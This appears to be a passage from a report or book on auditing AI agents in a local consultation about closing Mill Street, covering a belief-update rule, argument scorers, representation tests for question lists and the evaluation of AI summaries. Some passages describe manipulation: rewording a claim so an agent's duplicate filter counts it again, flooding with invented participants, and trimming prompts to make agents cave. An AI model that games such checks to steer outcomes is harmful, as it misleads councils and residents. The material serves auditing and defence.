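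A changed statement may not reflect a settled change inside the model. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked agents for facts such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, which requires the unstated step of identifying Spain. Scripted peers then unanimously gave a wrong answer, such as Rome. In three of the four models, agents that switched to the peers' answer still had a detectable trace of the original country in their internal activity, strong in one model and modest in two. When Ni and Zou changed the prompt to hide the agent's own earlier answer, the share of Qwen3.5-4B agents that gave in rose from 8% to 89%. Opinions may behave differently from these factual answers, but a supplier who trims old messages from the prompt to save money might make a stubborn café owner pliable without changing any of the arguments.

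### How the Belief Engine updates a stance

The Belief Engine, which keeps an agent's stance in a program outside the language model, works through five steps for each incoming message.

1. A language model splits the message into separate claims and marks each as for or against the proposition. Anecdotes and rhetorical questions count too, reworded as plain claims.
2. A scorer gives each claim a strength between 0 and 1. The scorer is either a language model or a smaller classifier trained on human ratings.
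3. The program stores each claim with its side, strength and source. If a new claim closely resembles a stored claim on the same side, only the stronger one stays active and the program archives the other.
4. The program recomputes the stance from the active claims.
5. The language model writes a reply. It receives the stance as one of ten levels of intensity, along with the strongest active claims from both sides and the latest messages.

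The fourth step uses this rule:

L = Σ p · ln(1 + s · γ)

S = 2σ(L) − 1

The sum Σ runs over all active arguments. For each one, p is +1 if it supports the proposition and −1 if it opposes it, and s is its strength. The weight γ is a (prior anchoring) for seed arguments, which the researchers supply to give the agent its initial position, and u (evidence uptake) for arguments from the debate. The natural logarithm, ln, turns each argument into an amount that the program can add up, and the total L is the log-odds of support. The logistic function σ(L) = 1 / (1 + e^−L) converts L into a number between 0 and 1, which the last step rescales to a stance S between −1 and 1.

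The rule is easy to calculate by hand because adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying the original numbers. The odds start at 1, which means perfect balance. Each supporting argument multiplies the odds by 1 + sγ, and each opposing argument divides them by 1 + sγ. The stance is then (odds − 1) / (odds + 1).

The café owner's agent starts with two seed arguments and then hears two from the florist. Anchoring is 0.4 and uptake is 0.5.

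| Argument | p | s | γ | Effect on the odds | Stance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables outside would bring in customers | +1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | × 1.32 | 0.14 |
| Children could cross safely to school | +1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | × 1.24 | 0.24 |
| Vans could not reach the shops | −1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | ÷ 1.45 | 0.06 |
| Traffic would move to the back streets | −1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | ÷ 1.35 | −0.09 |

The agent's stance on the closure starts the debate at 0.24 and ends at −0.09. With this record, the auditor can give the councillors a better answer than the transcript alone allowed. Without the argument about delivery vans, the agent would have ended at 0.10, and without the argument about traffic, at 0.06. The argument about vans moved the agent further, but the agent would still have favoured the closure if it had heard only one of the two.

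The record also shows how much the agent's final stance depends on the chosen settings. With uptake at 0.2 instead of 0.5, the same four arguments leave the agent at 0.10, still in favour. As with the voting rule, the operator should fix and justify the settings before anyone sees a result.

The rule takes its form from Bayesian updating, the standard method for revising a probability given new evidence. A true Bayesian calculation would require an estimate of how much more likely people are to hear about stranded vans if the closure is a bad idea than if it is a good one. The engine uses a quality score and a setting instead, so a stance of −0.09 is a position on a scale, and the councillors shouldn't read it as a probability that the closure would fail.

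### Checking what goes into the sum

Suppose the scorer halves the strength of both opposing arguments, from 0.9 to 0.45 and from 0.7 to 0.35. The agent now ends at 0.06, still in favour of the closure. An auditor who recalculates the stance from the stored records will get the same 0.06, because the records already contain the wrong strengths, so finding the error requires a separate audit of the scorer.

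The engine's classifier was trained on 30,497 short arguments that Gretz, Friedman and colleagues (2019) assembled at IBM for *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking*. Ten people rated each argument by saying whether they would recommend that a friend use it unchanged in a speech, regardless of their own opinion. The raters barely agreed on which arguments were good. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement averaged 0.12, compared with 0.83 when they judged which side an argument was on.

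Bad grammar also counted against an argument. One of the low-quality examples Gretz and colleagues print, about student loans, is full of errors and scores 0.05. A scorer trained on such ratings might score residents lower for writing poor English, although the engine's extractor may remove some of the mistakes when it rewords each claim before scoring. Rewording can also change the meaning, so the log should keep the resident's original sentence beside the claim.

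Yang and colleagues tested both kinds of scorer on 100 arguments from the IBM collection. The classifier's scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.720, on the kind of material it had been trained on. The language model's scores correlated with them at only 0.089. On this evidence, an operator who lets a general chatbot judge the strength of arguments would be giving the rule inputs that are close to noise. The classifier's higher correlation shows only that it imitates the raters, not how much a good argument should change anyone's stance.

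No universal answer key exists for argument quality. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (Romberg, Maurer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 103 collections of rated arguments and concluded that several valid assessments of the same argument can coexist. Only 24 of the collections preserved individual raters' judgments, and the creators of 45 gave no information about who the raters were. For Mill Street, the auditor could ask residents on both sides to rate a sample of local arguments, then compare their ratings with the scorer's, separately for supporting and opposing arguments. If residents rate the two groups equally on average but the scorer rates the opposing arguments 0.2 lower, the scorer is shifting every stance towards closure. The auditor should keep the shopkeepers' ratings separate from the parents', since an average could hide a serious disagreement about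 deliveries.

The council might also do without a scorer. Yang and colleagues tried giving every new argument the same strength, about 0.85, and could not establish whether graded scores changed how far apart the agents ended up. A comparison on human discussions was also inconclusive. Equal weights would remove one source of hidden bias, but a throwaway remark would count as much as a shop's delivery schedule. The result would also depend more on how the extractor counts arguments.

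Splitting one argument into several claims, or assigning it to the wrong side, can change the agent's final stance considerably. On the same 100 inputs, each containing a single argument, the extractor split 20 into several claims. If it split the florist's point about vans into three claims of strength 0.6, none similar enough for the program to merge, the café owner's agent would end at −0.29 instead of −0.09. The extractor got the side right in 94 of the 97 cases where it found a claim, but if it took the argument about traffic as support for closure, the agent would end at 0.21. Residents' comments will often be messier than these test inputs.

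Merging similar claims protects against repetition. When Yang and colleagues fed the engine equivalent evidence three or five times, the stance did not change. The protection depends on a similarity threshold, which they varied between experiments, and someone who knows about it can evade it by rewording a claim. Ten versions of the parking company's case, each worded differently enough to count as new and scored at 0.7, would move the stance of the café owner's agent from 0.24 to −0.85.

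### Why the log must name the version of the rule

The worked example uses a rule that recalculates the stance from the active arguments each time. An earlier version of the engine kept a running total instead. When a stronger version of an argument replaced a weaker one, the earlier engine changed which record was active but did not update the total, which still included the weaker version's contribution and omitted the stronger one's.

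Suppose the florist first mentions vans in passing, and the scorer gives the claim 0.3. She later makes the point properly, and the new claim, scored 0.9, replaces the first. The current rule gives −0.09, as before. The earlier rule would still count the vans at 0.3 and report 0.03. An auditor who applied the current rule to the active records would find the logged stance wrong and might suspect tampering, although the program had only followed the earlier rule. Yang and colleagues note that, in general, nobody can reconstruct those older trajectories from the final set of active arguments.

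A third version starts from a fixed stance and leaves the seed arguments out of the sum, so the anchoring setting doesn't affect the number. The published experiments use all three versions. The released code keeps them under separate names, and an operator should do the same, storing the version with every update along with the scorer, the similarity threshold and the settings. Otherwise a log may show an anchoring value of 0.4 for a debate in which anchoring had no effect.

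### Tests in debates between AI agents

The record is useful to the council only if the agent's words follow the stored stance. To test this, Yang and colleagues set the stance to 21 positions from −1 to 1 on each of ten propositions and had a language model write three responses at each position. A second model scored the responses without seeing the assigned stance. The correlation between assigned and expressed stance was 0.959, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

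Correlation can stay high even when stances change, though. If five agents hold stances of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and their texts shift −0.5 to −1 and 0.5 to 1, the correlation is still 0.95. *Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien et al., 2026) found a similar pattern when one call to a model wrote an argument from an assigned stance and a second call read the stance back. With GPT-5.4 in its default configuration, "agree strongly" was preserved more than 99% of the time and "agree" only 15%, mostly because the second call read moderate positions as strong ones. None of the nine models tested preserved more than 70% of stances by default.

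The Belief Engine's texts erred slightly in the other direction, expressing extreme stances a little more mildly than assigned. The average error was 0.144, and the café owner's agent ended at −0.09, so a reader could easily mistake its closing statement for mild support. Language models both wrote and judged the texts, and Yang and colleagues say a test with human readers still needs to be done.

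Uptake and anchoring worked as intended. In debates on compulsory voting, an agent running on GPT-4o-mini began with a stance of about 0.93 and faced 15 rounds of counterarguments. It ended at 0.81 with uptake at 0.2 and at −0.49 with uptake at 1. In a separate series, raising anchoring from 0.2 to 1 moved the final stance from −0.37 to 0.80. But with uptake at 1, agents built on two other language models ended at −0.96 and −0.99. Because replacing the language model changed the outcome even under the same settings, an audit of the old model would not cover its replacement.

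The main alternative to the engine is to ask a language model to keep track of its own stance. Yang and colleagues ran 150 debates on five topics, with one agent starting at 0.75 and the other at −0.75. A judge that did not know which method had produced the agents' final texts placed them 0.53 apart on average when the agents used the engine. The gap was 1.12 when the prompt only told agents to reconsider after each message, and 1.02 when they also received retrieved arguments.

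Yang and colleagues warn that closer positions need not be truer, more realistic or better reasoned, though a smaller gap may look like success, especially to a council that hopes for consensus. Part of the narrowing may come from how many reasons are counted. In a related study of theirs, storing each reason separately, instead of keeping one record per message, cut the final gap by 1.09. The extractor found more than six claims in an average message. At the uptake of 0.2 used in these debates, 13 opposing arguments of strength 0.85 would move an agent from 0.75 to neutral if nothing offsets them, so a talkative opponent could do this in a few messages.

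The comparison also covers only five topics. The engine produced the smallest gap on all five, but its margin was more than 1 point on social media and only 0.2 on journalism. With so few topics, even a unanimous result gives a p-value of 0.0625 in the strictest check Yang and colleagues ran, above the customary 0.05 threshold.

Simulated groups are also known to agree too readily. *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu et al., 2025) had language models play real people who had discussed a controversial statement in groups of four. Among the people, the standard deviation of private opinions within a group fell by 0.10 over the discussion. When Llama-3.1-8B played the same people without special training, it fell by 0.34. A council that rehearsed its consultation with such agents might expect a compromise on Mill Street that the residents would not reach.

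### Replaying human discussions

Chuang and colleagues' data allow a harder test of the update rule. The researchers recruited Americans online and kept complete records for 2,788 people in 697 groups of four, covering 107 topics. Each person privately gave an opinion on a six-point scale, met each of the other three members in turn for a short exchange of posts and a four-minute chat, and then privately gave an opinion again. The records include both opinions and what each person read in between.

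Yang and colleagues replayed 2,495 of these histories. Each participant's first opinion replaced the seed arguments, with anchoring as its weight. The engine extracted arguments only from the messages the participant had received, not the ones they had written, and updated the stance in the order the messages arrived. The researchers chose the settings on some discussion groups and measured the error on others, using root mean squared error, which gives large misses extra weight.

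| Participants | Number | Error if nobody changes | Error with the engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,495 | 0.489 | 0.466 |
| Moved in the direction of the evidence | 542 | 0.718 | 0.395 |
| Moved against the evidence | 400 | 0.737 | 0.662 |
| Did not move | 1,379 | 0.000 | 0.006 |

(The total includes 174 people who moved although the evidence they received was weak or mixed.)

Across all participants, the engine does about 5% better than assuming that nobody changes their mind. An error of 0.466 is large on this scale, where neighbouring answers are 0.27 to 0.49 apart. The engine does much better for people who moved with the evidence, but that result overstates its accuracy, because Yang and colleagues sorted participants by how their opinions had changed and then fitted separate settings to each group. Nobody could sort people this way in advance, since a person's group depends on the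 final opinion that the engine is supposed to reproduce. They present the breakdown as a diagnosis of where the rule fits, and it doesn't show that the engine can predict how a particular resident will respond.

Of the 942 people who moved after receiving evidence that pointed clearly one way, 42% moved the other way, and they are the most instructive cases. The settings that fit them best have uptake close to zero, so the rule gives almost no weight to what they read, and the small improvement must come from reweighting their first opinion. The replay can't establish why they moved. Some may have distrusted their partner or found the arguments so poor that they hardened against them, and the extractor may have misread others' conversations. The replay does show that a person can become more supportive after hearing mostly opposing arguments, a result the engine's rule cannot produce with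 correct inputs and ordinary settings.

Over half the participants didn't change their stance at all, perhaps because the sessions were short, online and among strangers. Yang and colleagues caution that members of a citizens' assembly arrive expecting to listen and compromise. Settings fitted to these chats would therefore be a weak basis for simulating an assembly on Mill Street.

### Inferring a hidden anchor from behaviour

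An auditor may also face an agent whose supplier never built a belief model into it. One option is to work backwards from its statements. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, start from a puzzle in group discussions between AI agents. In the simplest mathematical models of opinion, people move towards the average of their neighbours, so nobody can end up more confident than the most confident person was at the start. Pokharel and Dantu's agents sometimes did exactly that. They propose that each agent has a hidden anchor, a position that keeps pulling on it whatever its neighbours say. In each round,

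new opinion = old opinion − α · (old opinion − neighbour's opinion) − β · (old opinion − anchor)

where α is the strength of the neighbour's pull and β the strength of the anchor's. Suppose an agent puts the chance that a closure would reduce accidents at 0.60, its neighbour says 0.50, and its hidden anchor is 0.90. With α at 0.3 and β at 0.34, the neighbour pulls it down by 0.03 and the anchor pulls it up by about 0.10. It ends the round at 0.67, higher than either agent began.

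Pokharel and Dantu observed only the opinions and estimated everything else from them. Three agents diagnosed a disease from a list of symptoms and revised their answers over five rounds. The experiment used three language models and ten cases, each repeated three times. To check that the anchors did not just fit noise, the researchers estimated them from two repetitions and predicted the changes in the third. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average change, the method scored 0.44 for Llama-3.1-70B, 0.08 for Qwen3-32B and −0.94 for gpt-oss-20b. For the last two, simpler models without a hidden anchor predicted at least as well.

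The positive result therefore rests on one model and one medical task, as Pokharel and Dantu acknowledge. They add that a single run identifies only the product of β and the anchor. Separating the two requires several runs, they say, and is unreliable when the pull is weak. They do not show that the anchor matches anything inside the model.

The replay of human discussions gives another reason to be cautious about inferring an agent's settings from its final stance. For 958 of 2,441 participants, Yang and colleagues found two different pairs of uptake and anchoring settings that led from the same evidence to the same final stance. In 869 of those cases, the two paths were at least 0.20 apart at some point. If an operator stores only the first and last opinions, an auditor often can't tell a responsive agent from a stubborn one.

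Inference from behaviour is still useful because it requires only repeated runs and the agent's stated probabilities. If the café owner's agent keeps becoming more confident than anyone in the debate has been, an auditor has reason to suspect an influence from outside the debate and to ask for the prompt. The Belief Engine provides much firmer evidence about its own updates, but only for agents built to use it.

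### From a rehearsal to a live consultation

Yang and colleagues designed the engine for simulated participants, and the rehearsal on Mill Street is close to that purpose. But the rehearsal's log would look just as orderly if real café owners reasoned completely differently, because the researchers impose the stance on the language model from outside. A sceptic could say that the engine makes change traceable only by replacing the process people wanted to trace.

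That objection is fair if the aim is to discover what a language model believes, but it matters less when a council has to answer for an agent it put in front of the public. With or without the engine, somebody's choices determine how such an agent responds to arguments. The engine lets the florist see that uptake was 0.5 and that her point about vans scored 0.9, and she can dispute either number, whereas a prompt telling the agent to "reconsider your position if persuaded" gives her nothing comparable to dispute. The danger is that the council will believe the numbers are right because the log is tidy.

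In the live consultation, the AI facilitators in residents' online groups are supposed to have no view on the closure. Giving a facilitator a stance that shapes its replies would make it steer residents by design, so the records of individual arguments are more useful there. A facilitator could store each claim with the resident's original words, the side it supports and the time, and note which claims it used when it wrote a question or recap. Residents could then correct a claim that misstated their point, and an auditor could count how often the facilitator presented each side's arguments to the group.

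The engine's method of choosing arguments would need to change first. It divides the available places between the two sides in proportion to the number of active arguments on each, then rounds. With five places, 19 arguments for closure and one against, supporters get all five. The facilitator's recap would leave out a lone florist's objection, although the auditor could at least see why from the records.

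A company might instead use the rule to estimate what each resident thinks as the discussion goes on. The replay gives little support for this. The company would do better to ask the resident than to rely on the estimate, and the same is true of predictions from the Habermas Machine's personalised reward model.

Every debate the engine generated was between two agents and about one proposition. Yang and colleagues expect the rule to extend to larger groups, since it doesn't depend on how many people are talking, but they have not tested this. A group would also need further rules, such as when an agent should speak. To capture the partial agreement that a single score misses, they suggest keeping a separate stance for each sub-issue, such as safety, trade and deliveries, but how to combine these into a position on the closure is an open question. The experiments also don't cover residents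 who know their words are being scored and write accordingly.

For the rehearsal, the council can at least run the same arguments at several levels of uptake and anchoring, with more than one scorer, and report only the results that hold in every run. This would exclude the prediction that the café owner will turn against the closure, since her agent stays in favour when uptake is low.

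## Checking whether summaries and questions represent the participants

Once the live consultation opens, the councillors see very little of what residents write, because a language model condenses 1,000 comments into one page. The council also holds an evening with a panel of traffic experts, who have time for only a few of the questions residents submit. An auditor has to find out whose concerns are included in the summary and in the questions the panel answers.

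Two tests can check whether a text represents the participants, and they can give different results for the same text. Under the group test, any large enough group with a shared concern is entitled to a place on a short list. In the individual test, people say how well a text captures what they think.

### A claim for every large enough group

The group test uses a condition called justified representation, which Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2014) proposed in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* for elections in which voters approve as many candidates as they like. On Mill Street, the candidates are questions and the winning committee is the list sent to the experts. If n people share a list with k places, a group of n/k people is large enough to deserve one place. The list meets the condition if, whenever at least n/k people all approve of the same question, at least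 one of them approves of a question on the list.

Suppose 12 residents share three places, so that any four with a shared concern have a claim. They propose five questions.

| Question | Who approves of it |
|---|---|
| Would a closure make the school crossing safer? | 5 parents |
| How fast do cars pass the school? | The same 5 parents |
| Where would parents drop off their children? | The same 5 parents |
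| When could vans deliver? | 4 shopkeepers |
| How long would the detour take? | 3 commuters |

Suppose the council takes the three questions with the most approvals, which are all about the school. This list fails because the four shopkeepers approve of none of them, although they all approve of the question about vans. If the van question replaces the one about dropping off children, the list passes. It still includes no question that the commuters approve of, but there are only three of them.

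Aziz and colleagues proved that some list always satisfies the condition, but that several prominent voting rules can fail to choose one. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compared selection methods on opinions Americans had written about the right to protest. On the two most divisive questions, picking the most approved opinions left at least as many people with no opinion they approved of as picking at random did. Methods built around justified representation did much better, especially for lists of two or three opinions.

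The condition is weak, however. Suppose one of the shopkeepers, a baker, has a child at the school and approves of the question about the crossing. The list with three school questions now passes, because every group of four that wants the van question includes the baker. The other three shopkeepers are no better off. Hafid and colleagues describe a related weakness, which is that two very popular opinions may be enough to satisfy the condition for a list of seven, leaving whoever compiles the list free to choose the other five. A stricter version, balanced justified representation, assigns every participant to one of the selected opinions, in groups as equal as possible, so that two popular opinions can't represent everybody.

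### When people care to different degrees

Approval is all or nothing, whereas residents may find a question somewhat useful. De, Gelauff and colleagues (2025), in *Question the Questions*, extend the audit to such cases. Each person i has a utility u_i(q) for every question q, which is a number for how much they would like the experts to answer it. Their utility for a whole list W, written v_i(W), is their utility for the question on it that they like best. The list fails if there is a group S of at least n/k people and a proposed question q for which

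min u_i(q) > max v_i(W), taken over everyone in S.

Even the member who cares least about the new question values it more than any member values any question on the list. These are invented utilities for the four shopkeepers when the list contains only school questions.

| Resident | Best question on the list | Question about vans |
|---|---|---|
| Florist | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Grocer | 0.35 | 0.85 |
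| Café owner | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Baker | 0.60 | 0.90 |

The lowest number in the last column, 0.80, is higher than the highest in the middle column, 0.60, so the four shopkeepers have a valid complaint and the list fails.

De and colleagues also measure by how much a list passes or fails. They divide the size of the largest group with a valid complaint by n/k, and a list fails if the result is 1 or more. Here the result is 4 / 4 = 1, so the list fails. If the van question is added to the list and the parents are content with their two remaining questions, the largest group with a valid complaint is the three commuters. The value then falls to 3 / 4 = 0.75, and the list passes.

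To find the largest group, the simpler of their two algorithms checks every question proposed for the list, using each participant's utility for the list as a threshold in turn. It counts the people who get no more than the threshold from the list but would get more than that from the proposed question. The largest count across all questions and thresholds is the size of the largest group. For the van question, a threshold of 0.30 finds only the florist, 0.35 adds the grocer, 0.40 adds the café owner, and 0.60 adds the baker. The other eight residents value the question at less than 0.30.

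With m questions and n participants, this takes time proportional to m·n². The faster algorithm sorts participants by their utilities and starts from the highest threshold. It adds everyone who values the new question above that threshold, then lowers the threshold step by step, each time removing the person whose utility for the list had set the previous threshold. It makes only one pass per question, so the time grows as m·n·log n. For 1,000 residents with one question each, that is roughly ten million steps instead of a billion, so the company could check a list during a coffee break.

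Because the measure compares utilities across people, a list can pass even when everyone in a group would prefer a question that isn't on it. Suppose the baker values the crossing question at 0.82 instead of 0.60. All four shopkeepers would still rather hear about vans than anything on the list. But the café owner's 0.80 for the van question is now lower than the baker's 0.82 for the list, so the four no longer count as a group with a complaint. The value drops to 0.75 and the list passes. An auditor should therefore take a pass to mean only that one particular kind of failure is absent.

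De and colleagues estimate the utilities by assuming that people value a question to the extent that it resembles the one they proposed, and they measure the resemblance with embeddings. They tested this measure on pairs of Quora questions that people had labelled as duplicates or non-duplicates. It scored a duplicate pair as more similar than a non-duplicate pair about 87% of the time. Lists optimised with one embedding model also passed audits with two other models.

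That shows the embeddings can be used to identify similar questions. De and colleagues leave it to future work with participants to test whether people value similar questions. The assumption that they do is more reasonable for questions than for opinions. "Would a closure help the shops?" and "Would a closure hurt the shops?" have similar embeddings, and the same expert answer would satisfy both people. The embeddings of "A closure would help the shops" and "A closure would hurt the shops" are just as similar, but nobody would accept one statement in place of the other. An auditor who applies the group test to the points of a summary should therefore ask residents which points they support instead of inferring it from the wording.

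### Moderators, optimised lists and AI-written questions

De and colleagues applied their audit to 12 expert panels from three online deliberations in 2023 and 2024, one about American electoral reform and two about AI products. Participants proposed between 48 and 293 questions per panel, and the moderators put between 7 and 11 to the experts. They compared the moderators' lists with random lists, with the best possible selection of participants' own questions, and with 100 lists per panel that the language model GPT-4o wrote from the proposals.

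| List | Lowest value | Highest value | Panels with a value of 1 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, average of 100 | 1.08 | 1.46 | 12 |
| Moderators | 0.74 | 2.23 | 6 |
| AI-written, average of 100 | 0.55 | 1.05 | 3 |
| AI-written, best of 100 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Optimised selection | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0 |

The moderators' lists failed on half the panels. The worst value, 2.23, means that one question the experts never heard would have served about 60 of the 293 question writers better than any question on the list. On three panels, the moderators' list did worse than the average random list.

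De and colleagues' claim that the AI-written lists consistently outperform the moderators' is true of the best of 100, but the average AI-written list won in ten panels and lost in two. The company on Mill Street can't assume that a single AI-written list will pass, so it should generate many, audit them all and keep one that does well.

The best AI-written list beat the optimised selection in three panels, tied in three and lost in six. The optimised selection also keeps residents' own words, which De and colleagues think may increase trust. However, while checking a list is quick, finding the best one is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast in every case as the number of questions grows. AI-written lists were quicker to produce for large panels and read more smoothly.

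This comparison favours the algorithms, because De and colleagues chose the optimised selections and the best AI-written lists with the measure they then used to score them. The moderators didn't know the measure and may have cared about other things, such as which questions the experts present could answer. Nobody asked participants which list they would have preferred.

The audit also covers only people who proposed a question, and its quality depends on the set of questions the auditor receives. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes how the Stanford platform that hosted these deliberations collects questions. Participants talk in separate rooms, ideally of 8 to 15 people. At the end, each participant may submit a question, and the room edits and ranks the questions and forwards two. Since April 2025, the platform can also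 generate an AI-written list of questions.

Suppose 120 Mill Street residents meet in 12 rooms of ten, and the experts have time for ten questions. One person in each room wants to ask about wheelchair access. Together, these 12 people have a claim to one of the ten questions, since 120 / 10 = 12, but each is outnumbered nine to one in their room, and their question may well rank too low to be forwarded. If that happens in every room, an auditor who receives only the 24 forwarded questions won't learn that anyone asked about wheelchair access, so the operator has to keep every submitted question.

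False participants can also change which groups have a claim. If the parking company adds 12 invented residents to the original 12, the number of people needed for a claim rises from four to eight, so the parents and the shopkeepers lose their claims and the invented residents gain one. Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (2026), in *Rules Before Oracles*, simulated a similar attack on a system that selects arguments to show to voters. When near-identical submissions flooded it, the share of the available reasons that voters saw fell from 0.81 to 0.34. With weights adjusted for the number of authors, the share fell only to 0.44. An auditor should check who the participants are before calculating how well a list represents them.

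### Asking people whether a summary captures their view

The largest study of the individual test is Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, which introduced a dataset called DeliberationBank. The researchers first collected 3,000 opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions about matters such as tipping, tariffs and health insurance. Five language models wrote 750 summaries of these opinions. Then 4,500 other people each wrote down their own opinion and rated one summary from 1 to 5 on four points:

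- representativeness, or how far it reflected their own perspective
- informativeness
- neutrality
- whether they would approve of policymakers using it

Each rater also compared the summary with another one. The raters had not written any of the summarized comments, so their ratings measure how well a summary captures the view of someone outside the group. On Mill Street, the auditor can improve on this by asking the residents who wrote the comments.

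Zhu and colleagues used most of these ratings to train a small language model, DeliberationJudge, to predict how a person with a given opinion would rate a given summary. They then used it to score summaries by 18 language models, all from 2025 or earlier. Its scores run from 0 to 1, with 0.125 corresponding to one point on the human raters' five-point scale. The best model averaged 0.622 over the four points and the worst 0.550, a gap of just over half a rating point. Scores improved as the models received more comments, up to about 100, then levelled off.

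To study minorities, the researchers collected another 1,000 opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. On both questions, all the models represented people who said yes less well than everyone else. The gap was up to 0.08 (about 0.6 rating points) on tariffs and about 0.02 (about 0.2 rating points) on how AI had changed people's lives. The gap on tariffs was as large as the difference between the best and worst models.

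In a wider check across all ten questions, software picked out opinions with unusual wording. The summaries represented these opinions less well by 0.036 on average, or 0.3 rating points, compared with 0.001 for groups picked at random. The gap was similar for every model.

These results are a good reason to test for minority gaps on Mill Street, but they are not precise estimates of what the auditor will find. People can be wrong about whether they are in a minority. A comment with unusual wording may be off topic, and a good summary would leave it out. DeliberationJudge produced all the scores, so the 18 models' results do not independently confirm the gap. If DeliberationJudge systematically underrates how well a summary matches an unusual opinion, every model will appear to neglect minorities.

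Zhu and colleagues tested two of the models on 500 and 1,000 comments and found no consistent advantage for comments near the beginning or the end. They concluded that position was not a major source of bias in their setting. The evidence for an order effect is therefore weaker than the study's opening pages suggest, since the abstract lists bias from input order among the risks of AI summaries and the introduction reports that summaries are sensitive to input order.

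This test could still miss an effect that matters to the council, because it checked for a general advantage of early or late positions and did not sort the comments by side. An operator might feed in comments by neighbourhood, or in the order they arrived, with a block of shopkeepers at the end. *Understanding Position Bias Effects on Fairness in Social Multi-Document Summarization* (2024) raised this question by grouping texts by their writers' dialect. For Mill Street, the auditor could run the summariser 20 times with supporters of closure first, 20 times with opponents first and 20 times in random order. If residents on both sides rate the three sets alike, the order is harmless.

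### Why an AI judge cannot replace the residents

Using a language model instead of people to rate summaries saves time, but its ratings may not match human ratings. When Zhu and colleagues gave general-purpose models the same instructions as the human raters, the correlation between the models' ratings and the human ones was at most 0.4 on each of the four points. Showing GPT-5 five examples raised its correlation to 0.42 for representativeness but left it at 0.12 for informativeness. DeliberationJudge's correlation with the human ratings averaged about 0.48.

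Even 0.48 is modest, since it means the judge accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in people's ratings. No judge could reach 1, because two people with the same opinion may rate a summary differently. But the 0.48 comes from the ten questions DeliberationJudge was trained on. When Zhu and colleagues tested it on two new questions, about phones in schools and flexible working, its rank correlation with human ratings fell from 0.47 to 0.20 for representativeness and from 0.44 to 0.05 for informativeness. Closing Mill Street would also be a new question, so the lower figures are the relevant ones.

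As with the reward model's predictions, random errors matter less than errors that mostly affect one group. Suppose the judge scores the summary 3.1 for shopkeepers and 3.5 for everyone else, and the auditor reports that the summary represents shopkeepers less well. When 50 people from each group rate the summary, both averages are 3.5. The judge had scored the summary too low for people who wrote short, blunt comments, and shopkeepers write more of those. The same kind of error could also hide a real gap, so the auditor has to compare the judge's scores with people's ratings separately for each group.

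The judge also may not reliably identify the best summariser. Its ranking for representativeness had a correlation of 0.60 with the human ranking across the five models whose summaries people had rated. With five models, a random ranking would match the human one at least that well about one time in six.

Running a judge several times removes some random variation. In a test of whether AI judges agree with people about summaries, *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that the majority verdict of three runs was one to three percentage points more accurate than a single run. Accuracy varied much more between models, from 59% to 79% on a single run. *Rating Roulette* also found that newer and larger models generally do better, so today's judges may well be more accurate than those Zhu and colleagues tested, but the auditor would still need local human ratings to check this.

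An audit that uses an AI judge should therefore report how reliable the judge is. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) divides reliability into four parts that would suit the report: how well the judge agrees with people, whether irrelevant features such as length or position change its verdict, whether several judges make the same mistakes, and whether the records show what happened when a judge gave an unusable answer. The third part matters because adding judges helps only if their errors differ.

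For small groups, the auditor doesn't need an AI judge. The 18 shopkeepers who voted on the website could each read and rate a one-page summary in a few minutes. Comparing large groups takes more people. If ratings have a standard deviation of about one point, the auditor needs roughly 40 people per group for a four in five chance of detecting a gap of 0.64 points, the largest that Zhu and colleagues found on tariffs. A gap of 0.3 points needs about 175 per group. An AI judge is better suited to an earlier stage, such as reducing 200 draft summaries to the five that residents will rate.

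### How much space a minority should get

A test can show that a summary covers the shopkeepers poorly, but not how much coverage they should have. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 comments favour closure and 100 oppose it. *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* (2023) distinguishes two standards. Ratio fairness gives each group a share of the summary equal to its share of the comments, so opponents get 30 words of a 300-word summary. Equal fairness gives every group the same share, so opponents get 150 words.

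The case for equal shares is moral. *Fairness for Whom?* (2021) traces it to the idea that society should redress undeserved inequalities. That argument is strong for groups such as speakers of different dialects, but weaker for the two sides of a policy question, because councillors who read 150 words from each side may think the town is evenly split.

*Summarizing User-generated Textual Content* (2018) describes an intermediate standard, "no adverse impact", borrowed from American employment law, but does not call any of these standards the best. US regulators use a rule of thumb that a group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate. If the Mill Street summary quotes 50 comments, proportionality gives opponents five quotations. If they get four, their selection rate is 4%, compared with 5.1% for supporters, and the ratio is just under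 four-fifths. For short summaries, the rule therefore allows almost no departure from proportionality.

*Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (2024) reports that most studies measure fairness by proportional shares, and describes this measure as limited. If 900 supporters on Mill Street all write that the crossing is dangerous, one sentence can cover them, while 100 opponents may have ten different objections. A summary that gave each side proportional space would repeat the point about the crossing and cut the objections. It would also give more space to anyone who submitted the same comment 300 times.

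The council needs the summary to show how many people hold each view and why. Printing "900 for, 100 against" at the top gives the numbers, so the text can explain the reasons, giving each as much space as a reader needs to understand it. A minority with a complicated case would get more than its proportional share of the text, but councillors would still know its size. The Habermas Machine's revised statements also gave minorities extra weight, but readers of a statement without such numbers could not tell how many people supported each part.

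The group test involves a similar but less visible choice, the length of the summary. If a summary makes five points, a group needs 20% of the residents to have a claim, so the 100 opponents have none. If it makes ten, the threshold falls to 10% and the opponents have a claim. Whoever sets the length therefore decides how large a minority must be to have a claim. The auditor should ask who set it and when, and should report the value from the group test as well as the verdict, because a five-point summary with a value below 0.5 would also protect groups of 10%.

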